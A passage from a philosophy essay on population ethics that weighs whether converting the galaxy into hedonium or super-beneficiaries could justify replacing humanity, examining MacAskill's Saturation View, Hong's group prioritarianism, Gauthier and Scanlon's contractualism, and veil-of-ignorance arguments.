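They are more cautious about flourishing in Aristotle's sense, where a being does well by exercising the capacities characteristic of its kind. They think a digital mind could flourish at least as much as a human being, but find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. Aristotle's view is probably the best theory of welfare for someone who wants to resist the replacement of human beings. If an oak and an otter each flourish in their own way, there may be no common scale on which one does a thousand times better than the other. But then there may also be no way to add up their welfare, as a utilitarian must.

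If we reject hedonism, each of the galaxy's new inhabitants would need more resources, because friends need memories and models of one another and an engineer could no longer remove everything except bliss. However, the estimate that one person's energy could support about 250 simulated minds is already for minds as complex as ours. Someone who adds up friendship and knowledge would therefore still prefer the simulated population.

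### Running the same bliss twice

A galaxy of hedonium would probably consist of copies, since engineers who had found the most efficient experience would have no reason to make any other. If running the same program twice produced only one experience, almost all of the copies would be wasted. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences that feel the same or one experience with two physical bases. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

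Bostrom defended Duplication mainly by pointing to what Unification implies. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no moral objection to doing it. The universe may also be infinite, in which case chance has almost certainly produced every possible human brain state somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing anybody did could add any pain or pleasure. It also implies that a brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, on entering a state no other brain had ever been in, and stop two minutes later, on entering a state another brain had already been in. The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom could find came from Arnold Zuboff, who thought that all conscious life belongs to one person.

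Even under Duplication, doubling the hardware does not always double the pleasure. Bostrom imagined splitting a computer lengthwise, wire by wire. An imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, but insulation along that line creates two computers, because each half would then respond separately if it received different inputs. If an engineer merely duplicates every logic gate and merges the signals again after each step, the halves cannot act independently and there is still only one mind. Building hedonium with thicker wires or redundant gates would therefore produce no extra pleasure.

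Bostrom argued that the quantity of an experience can be fractional. If the insulation leaks, or if unreliable components give the right outputs by luck, the machine might produce 0.85 of an experience. It would feel exactly like a whole one to the subject, but there would be less of it, in the sense that one person in pain is less pain than two. A galaxy built from unreliable chips could therefore contain much less pleasure than a count of its programs would suggest.

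Bostrom's arguments about the number of experiences are convincing, but they don't establish how much those experiences are worth in total. One can agree that a billion identical joys count as a billion separate experiences and still deny that they are a billion times as good as one.

### The case for variety

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, who developed its ideas with Christian Tarsney. It begins by describing two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives, and the best life is only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

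MacAskill thinks that Variety is better, but shows that two widely accepted principles, Pareto and Anonymity, imply the opposite. Under Pareto, if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare. If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare level of the best-off, with their lives left as different as before, the resulting world would be better than Variety by Pareto. It would also have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so the two would be equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

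The proof does not depend on what welfare consists in, so it applies to many theories besides hedonism. Anyone who prefers Variety must reject or restrict at least one of the principles. MacAskill restricts both to comparisons between worlds that contain the same types of experience.

His replacement for the simple sum works like a set of lamps above a colour wheel. Each point on the wheel is a possible type of experience, and similar types lie close together. Every good experience puts current into the lamps at its own point and nearby, in proportion to how good it is. As the current rises, each further increase adds less brightness, and there is a limit that no lamp can reach. The value of a world is the total brightness across the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences. In symbols,

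V = ∫ C(s) φ(I<sup>+</sup>(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I<sup>−</sup>(s)) ds,

where s is a type, I<sup>+</sup>(s) and I<sup>−</sup>(s) are the amounts of good and bad welfare at or near it, φ is a curve that flattens out as it approaches 1, and C(s) is the most that the type can contribute.

In a simple case with no bad experiences and no overlap between types, x units of one type of pleasure contribute 1 − e<sup>−x</sup> to a world's value. A hundred units of a single type are then worth about 1, while one unit of each of a hundred types is worth about 63. A total utilitarian would score both worlds at 100. Even if the same resources produced 250 times as much of the single type, the resulting 25,000 units would still be worth only about 1.

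The view still gives value to copies. MacAskill prefers a curve that stays almost straight until there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates, so a second identical blissful experience would be worth nearly as much as the first. He considered basing the view on Unification but decided against it. Under Unification, an exact copy adds nothing, but a copy with a slightly different shade of colour in the background adds its full value. The best future would then contain a huge number of almost identical lives, which is not what people who dislike uniformity want.

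### Does anyone benefit from the variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that anyone who swaps Homogeneity for Variety harms at least one person and helps nobody. The universe's greater variety would be no comfort to that person, since nobody in it benefits from the variety. In a follow-up to the draft, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill accepted that the view is about the pattern of value in the world. He pointed out that Thornley's principle would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for someone's welfare.

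MacAskill also answered by comparing the universe with a single life. If offered an immensely long life, few people would spend it all repeating their single best moment, even if they could never get bored. Someone who chooses a varied life does, in a sense, make part of it worse, since some days are less than perfect, but they have no legitimate complaint on those days. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, as utilitarians often say, the same reasoning should apply across lives.

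I find the reply about art more persuasive. The comparison with a single life is open to the complaint Rawls made against utilitarianism, that it treats many people as if they were one. The intuition is doubtful even within one life. A LessWrong reader commenting on *The Saturation View* imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, and would pick the amazing one every time. A commenter on the EA Forum version suspected that people count boredom twice. The inhabitants of Homogeneity are by definition as happy as can be, so any tedium has already been counted, but readers find it hard to stop imagining how dull the place would be.

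Thornley's objection has less force when nobody exists yet. An engineer who makes ten kinds of blissful mind instead of one harms no one, because the minds that would have existed in the uniform galaxy never exist. A total utilitarian can still object that the varied galaxy contains less total welfare, but no individual can make that complaint on their own behalf.

One can also value variety without including it in the formula. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and opposes MacAskill's attempt to map and score every possible experience. One reader of MacAskill's follow-up suggested that relationships might be part of welfare and might require people who differ from one another. Welfare would then be highest in communities, and the most efficient galaxy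 might consist of countless copies of an improved Earth. That reader found this much less disturbing than a galaxy of identical people, and I think many would agree.

### The price of a ceiling

If the value of each type of experience is limited, then whether a happy life here adds much to the world depends, strangely, on how many similar lives exist elsewhere, including among aliens we will never meet. The Forethought draft replies that each experience affects only a tiny region of the wheel, so values add up under ordinary conditions. That reply does not cover filling a galaxy with copies, which is far from ordinary.

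The infinite universe that Bostrom used against Unification is a problem here too. If every type of joy already exists infinitely many times, each type is already at its maximum intensity, and no good deed makes the world better. The draft's preferred remedy is to measure intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, so that one more joy adds an infinitesimal amount of value. Our options then no longer all rank as equal, but an infinitesimal seems a poor measure of the difference between a happy galaxy and an empty one.

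MacAskill considers suffering the most serious difficulty. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, adding more torture to a world that already contains a lot of similar torture makes it hardly any worse. If they don't, the badness of suffering has no limit while the goodness of joy does, and preventing even a tiny chance of enough suffering could take priority over creating any paradise.

To avoid the repugnant conclusion, MacAskill also assumes that barely pleasant experiences can light up only a limited part of the wheel. He points out that there seems to be no faint version of creative insight or orgasm. But he also says that we may draw the wheel however best fits our moral judgements, and a commenter on the EA Forum version called the assumption an ad hoc patch. If hedonium consisted of mild pleasures, the view's verdict on it would depend heavily on this assumption.

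### Would human lives be part of the variety?

Valuing variety gives a reason to include humanlike lives in the galaxy, but only once more efficient types of happiness are close to their limits. Suppose again that each type contributes 1 − e<sup>−x</sup>, and that an inhuman type of bliss yields 250 units for the resources that produce one unit of humanlike happiness. The next small amount of resources spent on the bliss adds value in proportion to 250e<sup>−x</sup>, while the first amount spent on humanlike happiness adds value in proportion to 1. Humanlike happiness becomes the better use of resources only when e<sup>−x</sup> falls below 1/250, when the bliss has reached 99.6% of its limit. With the curve x/(x + 1), which the Forethought draft uses in a toy example, the threshold is about 94%. Every other equally efficient type must also reach the threshold before the first humanlike life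 is worth creating.

One galaxy may not be enough to get that far. The draft suggests that lighting up nearly the whole wheel would take trillions of trillions (10<sup>24</sup>) of different forms of life or experience. It also gives an example of a type that saturates so slowly that getting more than halfway takes trillions of trillions of trillions (10<sup>36</sup>) of copies. On these figures, filling the wheel halfway would take about 10<sup>60</sup> experiences. If the Milky Way ran 10<sup>36</sup> simulated minds for ten billion years, and each had one experience per second, it would produce about 3 × 10<sup>53</sup>, too few by a factor of three million. Its builders would fill in the most efficient types and never reach the others. Twenty billion galaxies would produce about 6 × 10<sup>63</sup>, several thousand times the number needed.

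The calculation shows that the Saturation View can favour a galaxy of extremely varied hedonium with no people in it, though the figures are only illustrations and humanlike experiences might turn out to be among the efficient ones. MacAskill writes that even a future full of diverse and joyful lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were of human origin, since most kinds of possible experience would never occur.

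### Group prioritarianism

*Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) presents a theory designed to protect humanity more directly. Hong wanted a theory on which only welfare has value and acts are judged only by their consequences, but which still implies that super-beneficiaries should not replace us.

Most existing theories fail because they accept what Hong calls Beneficent Replacement, the principle that replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare, makes a population better. If 100 humans are replaced one at a time and every step is an improvement, the best population in the series is the last, with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. Theories that add up welfare accept every step, and so do theories that average it. So does a typical version of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off by taking the square root of each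 individual's welfare before adding. If the human has a welfare of 1 and the ten super-beneficiaries have 100 each, the replacement raises the weighted total from 1 to 100.

Hong's solution is to apply the curve to groups instead of individuals:

O(X) = g(w<sub>s</sub>(x<sub>s</sub>)) + g(w<sub>h</sub>(x<sub>h</sub>)).

Here x<sub>s</sub> and x<sub>h</sub> are the shares of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and humans, each w is the total welfare a group gets from its share, and g is a curve that flattens as welfare rises. Once the super-beneficiaries as a group are doing extremely well, a little more for humanity can add more goodness than a lot more for them.

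Suppose that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and g is the square root. If humans get x per cent of the resources and super-beneficiaries get y per cent, we maximise √x + √(1000y) with x + y = 100. The best division has y = 1000x, which leaves humanity about 0.1%, or 100 million of the Milky Way's stars. If g is a logarithm instead, each group gets half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. If g bends even more sharply, as −1/w does, humanity gets most of the galaxy, because humans need so many more resources to reach a given level of welfare.

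| Curve g(w) | Humanity's share if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient | If they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| √w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| ln w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 97% | 99% |

So the theory guarantees humanity a share, but the size of that share is almost entirely undetermined until someone chooses a curve. Hong's cases, which are meant to show that groups matter, may help a little with that choice. In one, people can either save 100 polar bears, who would each enjoy 5 units of welfare a year, or build a shopping mall that gives 1,000 people 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much welfare, yet many people would save the bears. This supports giving some priority to badly off groups, but it is hard to see how it could help us choose between a square root and a logarithm.

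The theory also needs a way to count groups. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and something like total utilitarianism if all minds form one group. Hong suggests that a relevant grouping should help explain large differences in welfare, which would separate humans from super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If a thousand such kinds existed and each counted as a group, humanity's share under the square root would fall from one part in a thousand to about one in a million, or 100,000 stars. Under the logarithm, it would fall from half to about 0.1%. Hong replies that nobody could make every new super-beneficiary a separate group, because society would have to treat each one in a completely different way. That may be true, but a thousand groups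 would be enough to reduce humanity's share this much.

Allowing new groups to add value would create another problem. Because the curve flattens, splitting one group into two can raise the total, so a society could apparently improve the world by slightly oppressing bald people and thereby making them a group. To prevent this, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. There is then no reason to create super-beneficiaries. But if they do exist, a future they share with humanity is better than one in which they have replaced humanity. The view also implies that creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse, which Hong admits is unsavoury.

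Finally, the formula can favour the rich. If a few royals are extremely well off and an astronomical number of people have lives barely worth living, the masses may have the greater total welfare. Under the formula, it can then be better to add one mediocre royal than to double the welfare of everyone else. Hong suggests either changing how welfare adds up within a group or accepting the result, since a rule that always favoured the masses might require human beings to give everything to insects.

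If super-beneficiaries are going to exist anyway, both theories can support a varied galaxy that includes humanlike lives. MacAskill's Saturation View would give these lives resources once the more efficient types of experience are nearly saturated, whereas group prioritarianism would give them a share from the beginning, though it could be as little as one part in a million. Neither theory reserves these resources for the people who are alive now. Simulated minds could supply the humanlike experiences that the Saturation View values, and new human beings could contribute as much to humanity's total welfare as existing ones.

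## Contractualism as bargaining and as justification to each person

Contractualism gives the people now alive a standing that adding up welfare does not, because its verdict depends on what they could accept. In both Gauthier's bargaining version and Scanlon's justification version, they decide what to accept knowing who they are.

### What hedonium brings to a bargain

Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement*, started from the observation that people who each pursue their own interest directly often end up worse off than they all could have been. If everyone who fishes in a lake takes as much as possible, the fish will soon be gone, though everyone would have done better under a quota. Rational people would therefore agree to limits on what they do. But none of them would accept terms that left them worse off than having no agreement, so hardly anyone would agree to be turned into hedonium.

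Hedonium cannot be a party to this sort of contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party must be able to contribute to what cooperation produces, or at least to threaten to disrupt it. Hedonium can do neither, so the other parties would gain nothing by conceding resources to it.

Hedonium can still benefit from a bargain if one of the bargainers wants it to exist. Suppose that an engineer knows how to build starships, everyone else owns the materials, and neither side can use the galaxy without the other. The engineer wants hedonium and values each star turned into it equally. Gauthier's rule compares the fraction of its maximum possible benefit that each side gives up, and makes the larger fraction as small as possible. If people keep a share x of the galaxy, the engineer concedes x. If people's benefit rises with the square root of their share, they concede 1 −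 √x. The larger concession is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when x is about 0.38. People therefore keep about 38 billion stars, and each side gets about 62% of its maximum possible benefit.

People may be easier to satisfy than that. If their benefit from a share x of the galaxy were x/(x + 0.0001), a ten-thousandth of the galaxy would give them half of everything they could want. They would then keep about 1%, and both sides would get about 99% of what they could have hoped for.

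This calculation doesn't depend on whether hedonium feels anything, so an engineer who wanted just as strongly to fill the galaxy with marble statues would get the same terms.

Andrew Cohen has suggested a way for such a being to acquire moral standing of its own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, Bob refuses to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If she agrees and then harms Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. The engineer could insist on a similar clause for hedonium. But Julia Tanner objected that standing acquired this way depends on which creatures the parties happen to like, and that they may agree to protect those creatures only when doing so requires little sacrifice. People are less likely to grow fond of hedonium, which has few of the qualities they like in dogs.

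The parties in Gauthier's bargain could not make Bob's demand, because he assumed that they do not care about one another's interests, and many contractarians also exclude concern for outsiders such as Rosko. On a strict reading, the engineer's wish for statues would then count in the bargain, but a wish to make happy minds for their own sake would not, which seems backwards. Donald Hubin argued that real people would not keep to a bargain that ignored what they care about. But Susan Dimock warned that if such concerns count, others can exploit the people who have them, as they have often exploited women brought up to put other people first. People who cared about hedonium might similarly have to supply all of it from their own share.

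### When people are the weaker party

The reasoning that excludes hedonium may also exclude some human beings, including those whose disabilities prevent them from ever contributing. Lawrence Becker proposed that contractors would insure themselves against being in that position. Even if this argument works for disability, it doesn't extend to hedonium, because no contractor risks becoming a pleasure program.

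Shulman and Bostrom think bargaining has the advantage that super-beneficiaries could not claim resources out of proportion to their power. But they think it comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'" and offers no guidance to a party who wants to help the weak regardless of what the weak can do in return.

The advantage also disappears if digital minds hold the power. Shulman and Bostrom note that competition from workers who can be copied could push wages below what a human being needs to survive, so people might have little to offer. Gauthier's "Lockean proviso" says that nobody may come to the bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off, which would forbid digital minds from seizing the Earth first and negotiating afterwards. But a contractarian has to defend the proviso by appealing to self-interest, arguing that people who start from a coerced position will not keep the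 agreement. Digital minds could ignore that argument if they were strong enough to enforce any terms they liked or to do without an agreement.

Human beings would then be in Rosko's position, and would survive only if some powerful mind cared about them. If the powerful minds preferred hedonium, the bargaining theory would give them no reason to leave anyone alive. Nicholas Southwood objects that a contractarian who does wrong has reason to be annoyed at having acted irrationally, but no reason to feel guilty. Powerful minds that killed everyone to make hedonium would not even have reason to be annoyed, because they would not have acted irrationally.

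### Justification to each person

In Scanlon's theory, weakness doesn't reduce a person's grounds for objecting. Someone with no power can reasonably reject a principle that lets others kill them for their atoms.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe two limits that Scanlon placed on the reasons people can give for rejecting a principle. The impersonalist restriction excludes appeals to the value of an outcome from no particular person's point of view, so nobody can reject a principle merely because the universe would contain less pleasure under it. The individualist restriction rules out adding up different people's complaints.

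Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* gives a simple account of how to apply these restrictions. A person has a complaint against an option if another available option would give them more well-being, and the complaint is stronger the more they stand to lose. Where complaints conflict, we compare them in pairs. If we can either cure a hundred people's headaches or save one other person's life, we compare each headache with the death. The person who would die has a stronger complaint than anyone with a headache, so we should save the life, even if there were a trillion headaches.

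Scanlon's own example is closer to the hedonium case. Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and is getting painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are enjoying. Scanlon held that we must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's pleasure matters as much as Jones's pain.

Each living person has a far graver complaint against the complete conversion of the galaxy than Jones has against the broadcast. The conversion would kill them, and in a civilisation that had ended ageing it might deprive them of a billion years of life. Even if we allow the 10<sup>36</sup> simulated minds that could replace humanity to complain about not being created, their number is irrelevant. If each would exist for only one blissful moment, none has anything at stake comparable to a human life.

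The ban on summing therefore defeats only the version of the utility monster that relies on numbers, not Nozick's original. Suppose the most efficient hedonium were one enormous mind that would spend ten billion years in bliss. That mind might have more to lose than any human being, and a pairwise comparison would then favour it. To resist this conclusion, a contractualist has to say either that the mind has no complaint because it does not exist, or that it is not the kind of being to which anyone owes a justification.

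### Minds that nobody has made

The main contractualist argument that uncreated beings have no complaint comes from work on human extinction. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considered four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns concluded that contractualists can accept only the last two.

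Beard and Kaczmarek quote the argument against the first reason, which is that wronging someone involves failing to take their interests into account. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create a certain person, that person never exists, so nobody bears a burden from the principle. Existence isn't an interest either, because someone has to exist to have interests. This argument applies equally to hedonium.

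A contractualist who accepts this argument also cannot object that converting the galaxy into hedonium would prevent future human generations or end music and science. On this view, the conversion is wrong because of the killing and the dread people would feel beforehand. If everyone alive freely decided to have no children and died contentedly of old age, and machines then converted the empty galaxy, it is hard to see who could complain. Shiller's plan for a voluntary and gradual replacement of humanity would apparently pass the contractualist test too, provided the last generations did not suffer from being the last.

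Beard and Kaczmarek reply that nothing in Scanlon's theory itself rules out complaints from possible people. But they reject defending such complaints by treating non-existence as equivalent to a life that is neither good nor bad, so that people who are never created are worse off than they could have been. Almost anything we do affects who will be born, so under almost any principle some possible people would have this complaint, and hardly any act would be permissible.

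Beard and Kaczmarek's own defence draws on Parfit's last paper. They argue that existence can be good for a person without being *better* for that person than never existing. When we decide whether to create someone who would be happy, only one of our options is good for that person. We can take account of the interests the person would have if created without supposing that someone who never exists has interests. They see no reason why burdens should be grounds for rejecting a principle if missed benefits are not. After all, if we could create someone whose life would be terrible, we would surely count that person's interests as a reason not to.

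The comparison with a terrible life is less helpful than it seems. Someone we create to suffer exists and has a complaint, but a happy person has no complaint if we create them and doesn't exist to make one if we don't. A contractualist can reasonably treat this difference as a reason to count the miserable and not the uncreated. But Beard and Kaczmarek are right that this position needs an argument, and that the formula about reasonable rejection does not settle the question.

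If Beard and Kaczmarek are right about possible people, and if their argument extends to pleasure programs, living human beings would probably still be safe. They do not think that the claims of possible people need be equivalent to those of existing people, so an existing person's complaint against death could come first. Elsewhere in the galaxy, nothing would outweigh the claims of uncreated minds, and leaving a star unused would need a justification. Because complaints compete one by one, the strongest would belong to the possible minds that each had the most to gain. A contractualist of this kind might have to build a few huge, long-lived minds even where a utilitarian would build vast numbers of momentary ones because they would produce more pleasure in total.

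### Small chances and the cost of not summing

Curran argues that future people often have weak complaints even if they count as much as the living. In one of her cases, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease, and Arthur already has it. We can either remove the group's risk or give Arthur a treatment that will almost certainly save him. Removing the risk would save 5,000 lives on average, but each member of the group loses only a 0.005% chance of survival if we treat Arthur instead. On an *ex ante* view, which compares people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, Arthur's complaint is much stronger than that of anyone in the group.

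An *ex post* view considers the people who will actually die, whoever they turn out to be. If the risks are independent, we can expect about 5,000 people to die without treatment, and each of them has a complaint as serious as Arthur's. But the catastrophes that longtermists worry about usually kill everyone or no one. If the case is changed to have that structure, there are 100 million complaints, but each is reduced by 99.995% because the treatment is so unlikely to make a difference, so Arthur wins on this view as well. Curran argues more generally in *Longtermism and aggregation* that scepticism about adding up benefits conflicts with giving priority to the far future.

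Curran holds the size of the population fixed and sets aside the question of who will exist, so the argument does not cover the creation of hedonium. It does apply when a utilitarian might ask people today to make large sacrifices for a slightly better chance that future minds will be happy. Even if those minds have complaints, the complaints are very weak because the sacrifices are so unlikely to make a difference to them. This reasoning would not apply to a civilisation that could convert the galaxy reliably.

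The same reasoning applies to more ordinary risks. Suppose a volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of killing them all, and a government can either protect the city or treat one dying patient, Donald. Protecting the city would save 5,000 lives on average, but pairwise comparison favours Donald on both views. Curran admits this is hard to accept. She suggests, among other things, assessing whole programmes of disaster prevention, since a government that protects many cities can be fairly confident of saving someone.

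Another option is partial aggregation, which lets complaints add up when each is serious enough to compare with the complaint on the other side. This would still exclude momentary pleasures, because a moment of bliss is no more comparable with a person's death than a headache is. But if the conversion created minds with long, rich lives, and if uncreated minds could complain at all, their complaints might be serious enough to add up. A contractualist who adopted partial aggregation to protect the city would then have to rely much more on the claim that uncreated minds have no complaints.

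### Hedonium that already exists

Once hedonium is running, a contractualist can no longer dismiss it as merely possible. A fault might turn some of it from bliss to agony, or someone might want to switch it off and reuse the hardware. On Gauthier's theory, neither would matter unless one of the bargaining parties cared about it. Scanlon's theory has more room for hedonium, but it is uncertain where hedonium would fit.

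An article in Politika explains that Scanlon's theory covers only the part of morality in which people make legitimate demands on one another on their own behalf. Torturing an animal for fun can still be immoral, but it doesn't violate what we owe to each other. According to Elmore, the capacities that Scanlon requires of those to whom we owe justification seem much more sophisticated than mere sentience. Hedonium might lack these capacities, however happy it is.

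Elmore also describes an extension that Scanlon allowed but did not endorse, in which trustees judge principles on behalf of animals and can reasonably reject any that permit cruelty. A sceptic might say that appointing a trustee for an animal already assumes that we owe the animal something, so the contract doesn't explain the duty. Scanlon preferred to explain how we should treat animals by the importance of pain to morality in a broader sense.

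On either approach, it is wrong to leave hedonium in agony, but the two may differ about switching it off painlessly. Scanlon's preferred approach offers no obvious objection to this, since nothing gets hurt. The trustees' answer would depend on how the hedonium divides into individuals. If it consists of minds that each last a second, switching it off between one second and the next kills nobody and only prevents the next minds from existing. If it is a single mind that would otherwise enjoy itself for billions of years, its trustee would have a stronger complaint than any human being could make, so giving hedonium trustees could bring back the problem of Nozick's utility monster.

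Trustees would at least help to protect life on Earth, because complete conversion would kill every animal as well as every human being.

### Digital persons

These doubts don't apply to a digital mind that can understand a principle and ask for a justification. Shulman and Bostrom propose two tests for how we treat such minds. Under the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of. Under the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came into existence.

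An accurate copy of a human brain running on a computer therefore has the same complaint against being erased to make room for hedonium as the original has against being killed. The two principles do not give hedonium the same status, because it differs from a person in both functionality and experience, so a contractualist can accept them and still deny that anyone owes hedonium a justification.

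A share of the galaxy reserved for *biological* human beings is harder to defend. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar privileges to justify oppression, and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. One could appeal instead to the special concern people owe to members of their own community. But digital persons who worked as advisers or personal assistants might belong to that community more fully than human strangers on the other side of the world.

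Scanlon's test could favour digital persons over humans in some conflicts. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an economy that constantly deletes adult digital minds to run newer versions on the same hardware. Such a mind could live for a very long time but can expect to live only briefly, which they suggest might give it an especially strong claim to more time. If the alternative to giving it more time is to give another century to a human who has already lived for a million years, the digital person seems to have the stronger complaint.

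As Curran notes, contractualism also permits, and may require, saving the greater number when each person has the same amount at stake. Suppose that the energy needed to keep one human being alive could sustain 250 digital persons, as estimated earlier, and that whoever doesn't get it will die. The ban on summing complaints does not protect the human being here, because each digital person has an equally strong complaint and there are more of them. A contractualist might answer that people may keep what they need to live even when others need it more, but that principle would hold only if the digital persons could not reasonably reject it.

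Limiting how many digital persons anyone may create would be an easier way to avoid the conflict. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict the practice, so a comparable limit on copying need not be discriminatory. Contractualism supports such a limit unusually well, because copies that nobody makes have no complaint against it.

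### The rest of the galaxy

Suppose that every person, biological or digital, has everything that could benefit them, that the animals are safe, and that most of the galaxy is untouched. An engineer proposes to fill the untouched part with hedonium, which would not kill anyone or take anything from them. Some people may find the idea hideous, but if their objection is only that the universe would be uglier, the impersonalist restriction excludes it. Scanlon's test would then permit the project. It would also permit everyone to leave those stars alone forever, which a total utilitarian would consider an immense loss.

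That conclusion depends on people having no use for any more. By Curran's definition, anyone who would be even slightly better off with another star has a complaint against using it for hedonium, while the uncreated hedonium has no complaint. Unless someone else objects, the star should go to the person. But the engineer is also a living person, and might reasonably reject a principle that sacrificed a life's work to give somebody else a trivial benefit. One enthusiast's objection could therefore count for more in favor of hedonium than the interests of 10<sup>36</sup> possible minds. How large a reserve the living can demand depends largely on how quickly further resources stop improving their lives. They would also have to consider their descendants, since people who will exist can object to a principle that leaves them poor.

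A theory can permit people to create hedonium without implying that hedonium makes the galaxy better. If a natural process were about to turn a distant, lifeless galaxy into hedonium, a utilitarian would consider this wonderful news. Scanlon's theory doesn't evaluate the event, because nobody has done anything. It would apply only if someone proposed to stop the process, and it would apparently allow them to do so.

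A contractualist can therefore accept the utilitarian ranking of all outcomes and still think it wrong to kill people to bring about the best one. Another might think hedonium is worthless but see nothing wrong with making it where it bothers no one. Shulman's remark that a joyless or wasteful future "might be OK" if current humans received a share is easiest to defend as a claim that such a future need not wrong anybody. A utilitarian who calls the same future terrible is ranking outcomes, so the two judgements are compatible. They conflict only if the utilitarian adds that people must always bring about the best outcome.

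Some philosophers reject the utilitarian ranking but still think the end of humanity would be bad. Frick (2017) argues in *On the survival of humanity* that we should try to sustain humanity because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only for the happiness it contains. Beard and Kaczmarek read this argument as keeping Scanlon's individualist restriction while weakening the impersonalist one. Unlike an appeal to complaints alone, Frick's argument gives a reason to keep human beings in the galaxy even if everyone alive would be content to die out.

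*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* rejects views of this type and argues that they inevitably run into conflicts. The choice between a human community and a star's worth of hedonium is an obvious example, because anyone who values both humanity and happiness has to decide how much of one is worth how much of the other. But Frick's reason may not require much. If what matters is that humanity survives, a modest population on one planet might be enough, and the value of humanity would not count against converting the other hundred billion stars.

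## Choosing without knowing who, or whether, one will be

Bargainers and people applying Scanlon's test know who they are. The veil of ignorance removes that knowledge so that nobody can tailor principles to themselves, and the verdict on hedonium depends on how much knowledge it removes. Choosers who know that they are living people will refuse to be converted into hedonium, but those who do not even know whether they will exist seem bound to agree with the total utilitarian.

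The economist William Vickrey described a choice of this kind in 1945 and Harsanyi did so in 1953, well before Rawls named the veil of ignorance. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, states the idea in terms of what is good for a person, which avoids questions about the chooser's tastes and attitude to risk. In this version, one distribution of welfare is at least as good as another if and only if an equal chance of each life in the first would be at least as good for an individual as an equal chance of each life in the second.

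Thomas also argues for this principle, which most users of the veil have simply assumed. Suppose that Ann has a welfare of 9 and Bob has 1. It doesn't matter which of them has which, so tossing a coin to decide who gets the 9 would be just as good. Each of them would then have a half chance of 9 and a half chance of 1. Their individual prospects would stay the same if the coin instead gave both of them 9 or both of them 1, so that arrangement is just as good too. Ann and Bob are now certain to have the same welfare, so we only need to ask how good the gamble is for one person.

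An egalitarian will object that sharing a fate is better than ending up unequal. Thomas replies that the egalitarian should then prefer the shared gamble even if every prize in it were slightly smaller, which would give both Ann and Bob worse prospects.

### Choosers who know that they are alive now

Suppose first that the veil hides only which of the eight billion living people one is. The chooser would reject complete conversion, because it would certainly kill them. The happiness of hedonium is irrelevant, because the chooser has no chance of being hedonium. A plan that gave people everything they could benefit from and converted the rest would be acceptable.

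Shulman probably had this in mind in assuming that choosers know they are persons. The assumption could also mean that choosers are sure to be persons whatever the outcome. But no persons survive complete conversion, so a chooser who is sure to be a person in that outcome must be one of its victims.

A veil this thin does not protect later generations. If selfish choosers know they are alive today, they have no reason to save anything for the people of 2300. Rawls first dealt with this by supposing that the choosers care about their descendants. He later asked them to pick the rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. Choosers who know they are human, but not when they live, would want a reserve that lasts. However, the size of the reserve affects how many human beings there will be, and a chooser who is certain to be one of them, however few there are, has no reason to want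 there to be many.

### Choosers who know only that they will exist

A thicker veil also hides whether one is a person, so the choosers know only that they will be some conscious being. Harsanyi thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected welfare. If a world contains n beings with welfare u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>n</sub>, the chooser's expected welfare is the average, (u<sub>1</sub> + … + u<sub>n</sub>)/n. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) presented the resulting theory as part of the utilitarian tradition. When every option contains the same people, the highest average is also the highest total, but a choice about hedonium changes the population enormously.

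A chooser who knows that they will exist, but not who they will be, would still choose hedonium over human beings. Suppose that each hedonium mind has a welfare of 10 over its existence and each human being has 1. The average is then 10 in a galaxy of hedonium and 1 in a galaxy of people. Even if the chooser could be one of the eight billion people who died in the conversion, the chance of that is only 8 in 10<sup>27</sup>, so they would accept the risk.

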